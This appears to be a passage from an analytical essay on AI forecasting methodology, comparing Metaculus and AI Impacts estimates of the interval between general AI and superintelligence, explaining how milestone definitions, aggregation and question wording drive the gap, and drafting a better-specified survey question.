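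If the Metaculus interval ends when AI matches the best humans at everything, it ends at about the point where the AI Impacts interval starts, since high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers every task. For example, weak AGI could arrive in 2028, AI as good as the best humans at everything in 2029, the same ability at less than human wages in 2030, and vastly better machines in 2036. The Metaculus interval would then be one year and the AI Impacts interval six, so someone certain of these dates would answer 100% to one question and 0% to the other.

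Definitions could therefore explain the whole gap, but the two groups also seem to disagree about AI progress in general. The Metaculus forecasts of October 2025 implied superintelligence between about 2030 and 2033, depending on how one combines them. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, according to Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI was 2042. Matching the best humans at everything requires nearly as much ability as HLMI, so the two milestones should arrive close together unless price is a serious obstacle. A difference of nine years or more suggests Metaculus forecasters expect faster progress.

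Groups often give different answers to the same wording. The two-year medians in Müller and Bostrom's four groups ran from 5% to 15%, a factor of about three in odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the earliest date for AI that reliably completes 8-hour software tasks (2028), followed by experts (2030) and the public (2037). Experts gave earlier dates than superforecasters in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports medians of 2046 and 2060 respectively for an AI that passes four tests much like those in Metaculus's AGI questions. A fixed correction to superforecasters' dates would therefore not fit both results.

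People who choose to take part can differ even more from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from AI Impacts to ask the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Besides self-selection, the paper lists several likely reasons for the difference: the adapted question included the word "unimpeded", respondents picked a band instead of giving their own number, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer.

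The difference in years explains much less of the gap. The same interpolation gives 39% for the November 2024 forecast, 46% for July 2025 and 47% for October 2026. The November 2024 forecast came thirteen months after AI Impacts' 2023 survey and was 29 points higher. AI Impacts' median had not changed since 2016. Its next survey came a month after the November 2024 forecast, so that survey's answers on superintelligence would allow a cleaner comparison.

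The two figures also come from different ways of combining people's answers. The 10% is a median of individual probabilities, while the 44% comes from a distribution that pools everyone's forecasts. Pooling alone could nearly double the figure if it works roughly like averaging, since answers to Müller and Bostrom's two-year question had a median of 10% but an average of 19%.

AI Impacts' format may also have lowered its answer, since asking about fixed periods roughly doubled the estimated wait for HLMI. If the format has the same effect here, the answer should be compared with a Metaculus forecast in which every interval is twice as long. That forecast would give about a 30% chance within 24 months, which is what the actual forecast gives for 12 months.

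With both adjustments, the figures become 19% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 34 points to 11. The adjustments come from other questions and could be badly wrong for this one. The end milestone and the choice of people would have to explain the remaining 11 points and also outweigh the effect of the earlier start. No published data separate these effects. The two forecasts are therefore poor evidence that Metaculus forecasters expect a faster takeoff than AI researchers do.

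### When one forecast limits another

Some forecasts can be compared even when their milestones differ. Within a single scenario, choosing an earlier starting milestone or a harder final one can't shorten the interval if the other milestone stays the same. So if a forecaster thinks weak AGI always comes before HLMI and gives a 40% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, she must give at most a 40% chance of superintelligence within two years of weak AGI.

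If two questions differ in both their start and end milestones, one answer still limits the other when one question has both the earlier start and the harder end, because both lengthen the interval. Casens's question has an earlier start than AI Impacts' but probably an easier end, so neither answer limits the other.

Comparing the forecasts also requires knowing which milestone comes first. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only has to be feasible, but weak AGI has to pass an Atari test. If nobody runs that test, HLMI could officially come first.

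*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, so it says that the earlier survey should predict earlier arrival, other things being equal. The earlier survey did give an earlier date (2040 compared with 2061), but the difference in respondents could also have produced that result.

These rules work best as a check on one group's answers. After the 2022 tournament, many of the forecasters took a follow-up survey. One question was about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Another asked whether output would ever do this by 2100. The event is the same and the second deadline is thirty years later, so the second probability should be at least as high. Hadshar gives these medians:

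| | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

The second median is lower in every group, which can't happen if the same people answer both questions consistently. People apparently thought the event was more likely when it was called "transformative AI" than when it was plainly described.

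Across forecasts, the rules can fail because the questions assume different things. Here a forecaster considers two scenarios equally likely:

| | Weak AGI | HLMI | Superintelligence | Interval from weak AGI | Interval from HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast scenario | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Slow scenario | 2036 | 2050 | 2070 | 34 years | 20 years |

In both scenarios, the interval from weak AGI to superintelligence is longer than the interval from HLMI. But a question that begins "If weak AGI arrives before 2030" covers only the fast scenario, so she is certain that superintelligence will follow within five years. A question that begins "If HLMI arrives before 2060" covers both scenarios, so she answers 50%. Her answers are consistent, even though she gives the higher probability when the five years start from the earlier milestone.

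The same thing can happen without a written deadline if people who picture weak AGI in 2027 also picture faster progress than people who picture HLMI in 2047.

### Definitions in reviews of AGI forecasting

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, concludes that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The review separates three stages: an ability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The review also argues that prediction markets probably give earlier dates than surveys because markets need narrow milestones that someone can verify.

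The review compares Bostrom's scale for takeoff speed with Christiano's definition. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in 28 months while world output grows by 5% a year, and output then doubles in a single year. This takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's definition.

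The review mixes up definitions of HLMI. Its summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter uses Müller and Bostrom's much weaker standard and attributes it to the AI Impacts survey. RAND says that language models wrote most of the text and that its researchers corrected drafts that conflated distinct concepts, but they evidently missed this error.

The abbreviation HLMI makes it easy to confuse forecasts that use different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of 296 machine learning researchers, uses it for both "high-level" and "human-level" machine intelligence. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence covers almost all economically relevant tasks, which is less than AI Impacts' "every task". Hadshar's comparison of published dates labels all its HLMI forecasts "human-level", including the one from AI Impacts.

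Accounts of a forecast can also omit its probability. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) says experts expect systems to move towards superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, but doesn't mention that the median probability was 75%.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compares Müller and Bostrom's results with a survey by Etzioni, who asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The paper says the two surveys look similar if one equates Etzioni's question with Müller and Bostrom's date for a 90% chance of HLMI. But Etzioni asked about a different milestone and, as the paper describes his question, didn't specify a probability. One could just as well equate his question with the date for a 50% chance, which was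 2040, roughly 25 years away, and the surveys would then look very different.

### Remedies and what they cost

RAND recommends standard question formats and resolution criteria. Shared definitions would make new forecasts easier to compare with each other, but harder to compare with old ones. If AI Impacts changed its definition of HLMI, its new results would not be directly comparable with those in its series going back to 2016. Any fault in a shared definition would also affect every forecast that used it.

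People can also apply the same definition differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. For the first group, any takeoff period measured from the arrival of AGI has already begun. The sample is small, but the spread is probably not due to chance.

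Giving different wordings to random halves of one sample measures the effect of the wording directly but makes the estimates less precise. If AI Impacts had split the 281 answers to its two-year question between two wordings and compared the shares of people answering above 10%, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,500 answers. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023, so it could get that many answers by asking fewer other questions.

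Asking the same people for both dates and the interval between them would show whether they expect a late start to mean a long wait. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does part of this for a different interval. It gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after that. Readers can't add the two to get a median of 2044, because the post doesn't specify how the wait depends on the date.

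Extra questions take time. Some respondents may just subtract one date from the other without thinking about the interval, though asking for the interval first would help. Surveying the same people again years later would show who had changed their mind, but many won't reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* could match only 49 responses with the 2016 survey, which 352 people had answered.

A named panel could date both milestones by one standard. Someone would have to pay its members, replace them over the decades and check that they have no stake in the result. The platforms would also have to share a panel for their forecasts to be comparable. If each chose its own, one panel could decide that a system reached the first milestone in 2030, and another that the same system reached it in 2032.

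### A drafted question

A question that uses these remedies might read:

> If an AI system meets Standard A before 2060, how long after that will an AI system first meet Standard B? A system meets Standard A if, working alone, it does at least as well as the median professional on at least 90% of 300 secret computer-based projects. Each project takes a professional between a day and a month, and the mix reflects the hours people worked in each occupation in 2025. A system meets Standard B if it meets Standard A and, on at least 18 of 20 secret research problems, gets further in a week than three leading specialists get in six months. For both standards, running the system must cost no more than paying the people it competes with, but it need not be on sale. Delays from any cause count, including bans and wars. Forecasters give probabilities for under 6 months, 6 months to 2 years, 2 to 5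 years, 5 to 15 years, and over 15 years or never. They do this once assuming that a system first meets Standard A before 2032 and once assuming that this happens later, and they also give the probability of each assumption. Seven named people with no financial stake will decide when a system first became able to meet each standard, whatever the date of their vote.

The interval can't be negative, because meeting Standard B requires meeting Standard A. "Never" is in the same band as "over 15 years", so the question can always resolve by the end of 2074. The two-year boundary matches the surveys' shorter window. The two sets of answers show how the interval depends on its start.

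The price condition can distort the measured interval. Suppose a system reaches the ability in Standard A in 2029 at ten times a professional's pay, and its cost halves every year. It would meet the price condition a little over three years later, in 2032. If an affordable system met Standard B in 2033, the official interval would be about one year instead of four. Without the price condition, though, the interval would start even if the first demonstration was too expensive for anyone to repeat.

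A lucky pass could end the measured interval too early. A system with an 85% chance of winning on each research problem falls short of the 90% that Standard B is meant to require, but it would still win at least 18 of the 20 about 40% of the time. If three companies each had such a system and tried once, the chance that at least one passed would be 79%. Requiring a second set of problems would reduce this risk but double the cost. One set takes 30 person-years of specialists' time (20 problems, three people, half a year each), which costs $9 million at $300,000 per specialist per year.

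Standard B also tests only research. A system could meet it and still negotiate or manage people no better than a typical professional, so meeting it would not justify the name "superintelligence". Adding tests in other fields would make the question more relevant but even more expensive to settle.

The judges would need access to systems that companies keep private. If a company met Standard A in secret and later deleted its records, the judges would set the start date too late. The question also doesn't specify who pays for the tests, and a company that expects new regulation as soon as it passes them has a reason not to take part.

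Nobody has answered this question yet, so there would be no earlier results to compare its first results with. AI Impacts could give it to half of the respondents in its next survey and the old superintelligence question to the other half. If the two-year answers were the same again, at 10%, that would be good evidence that respondents respond only to the gist of the question.
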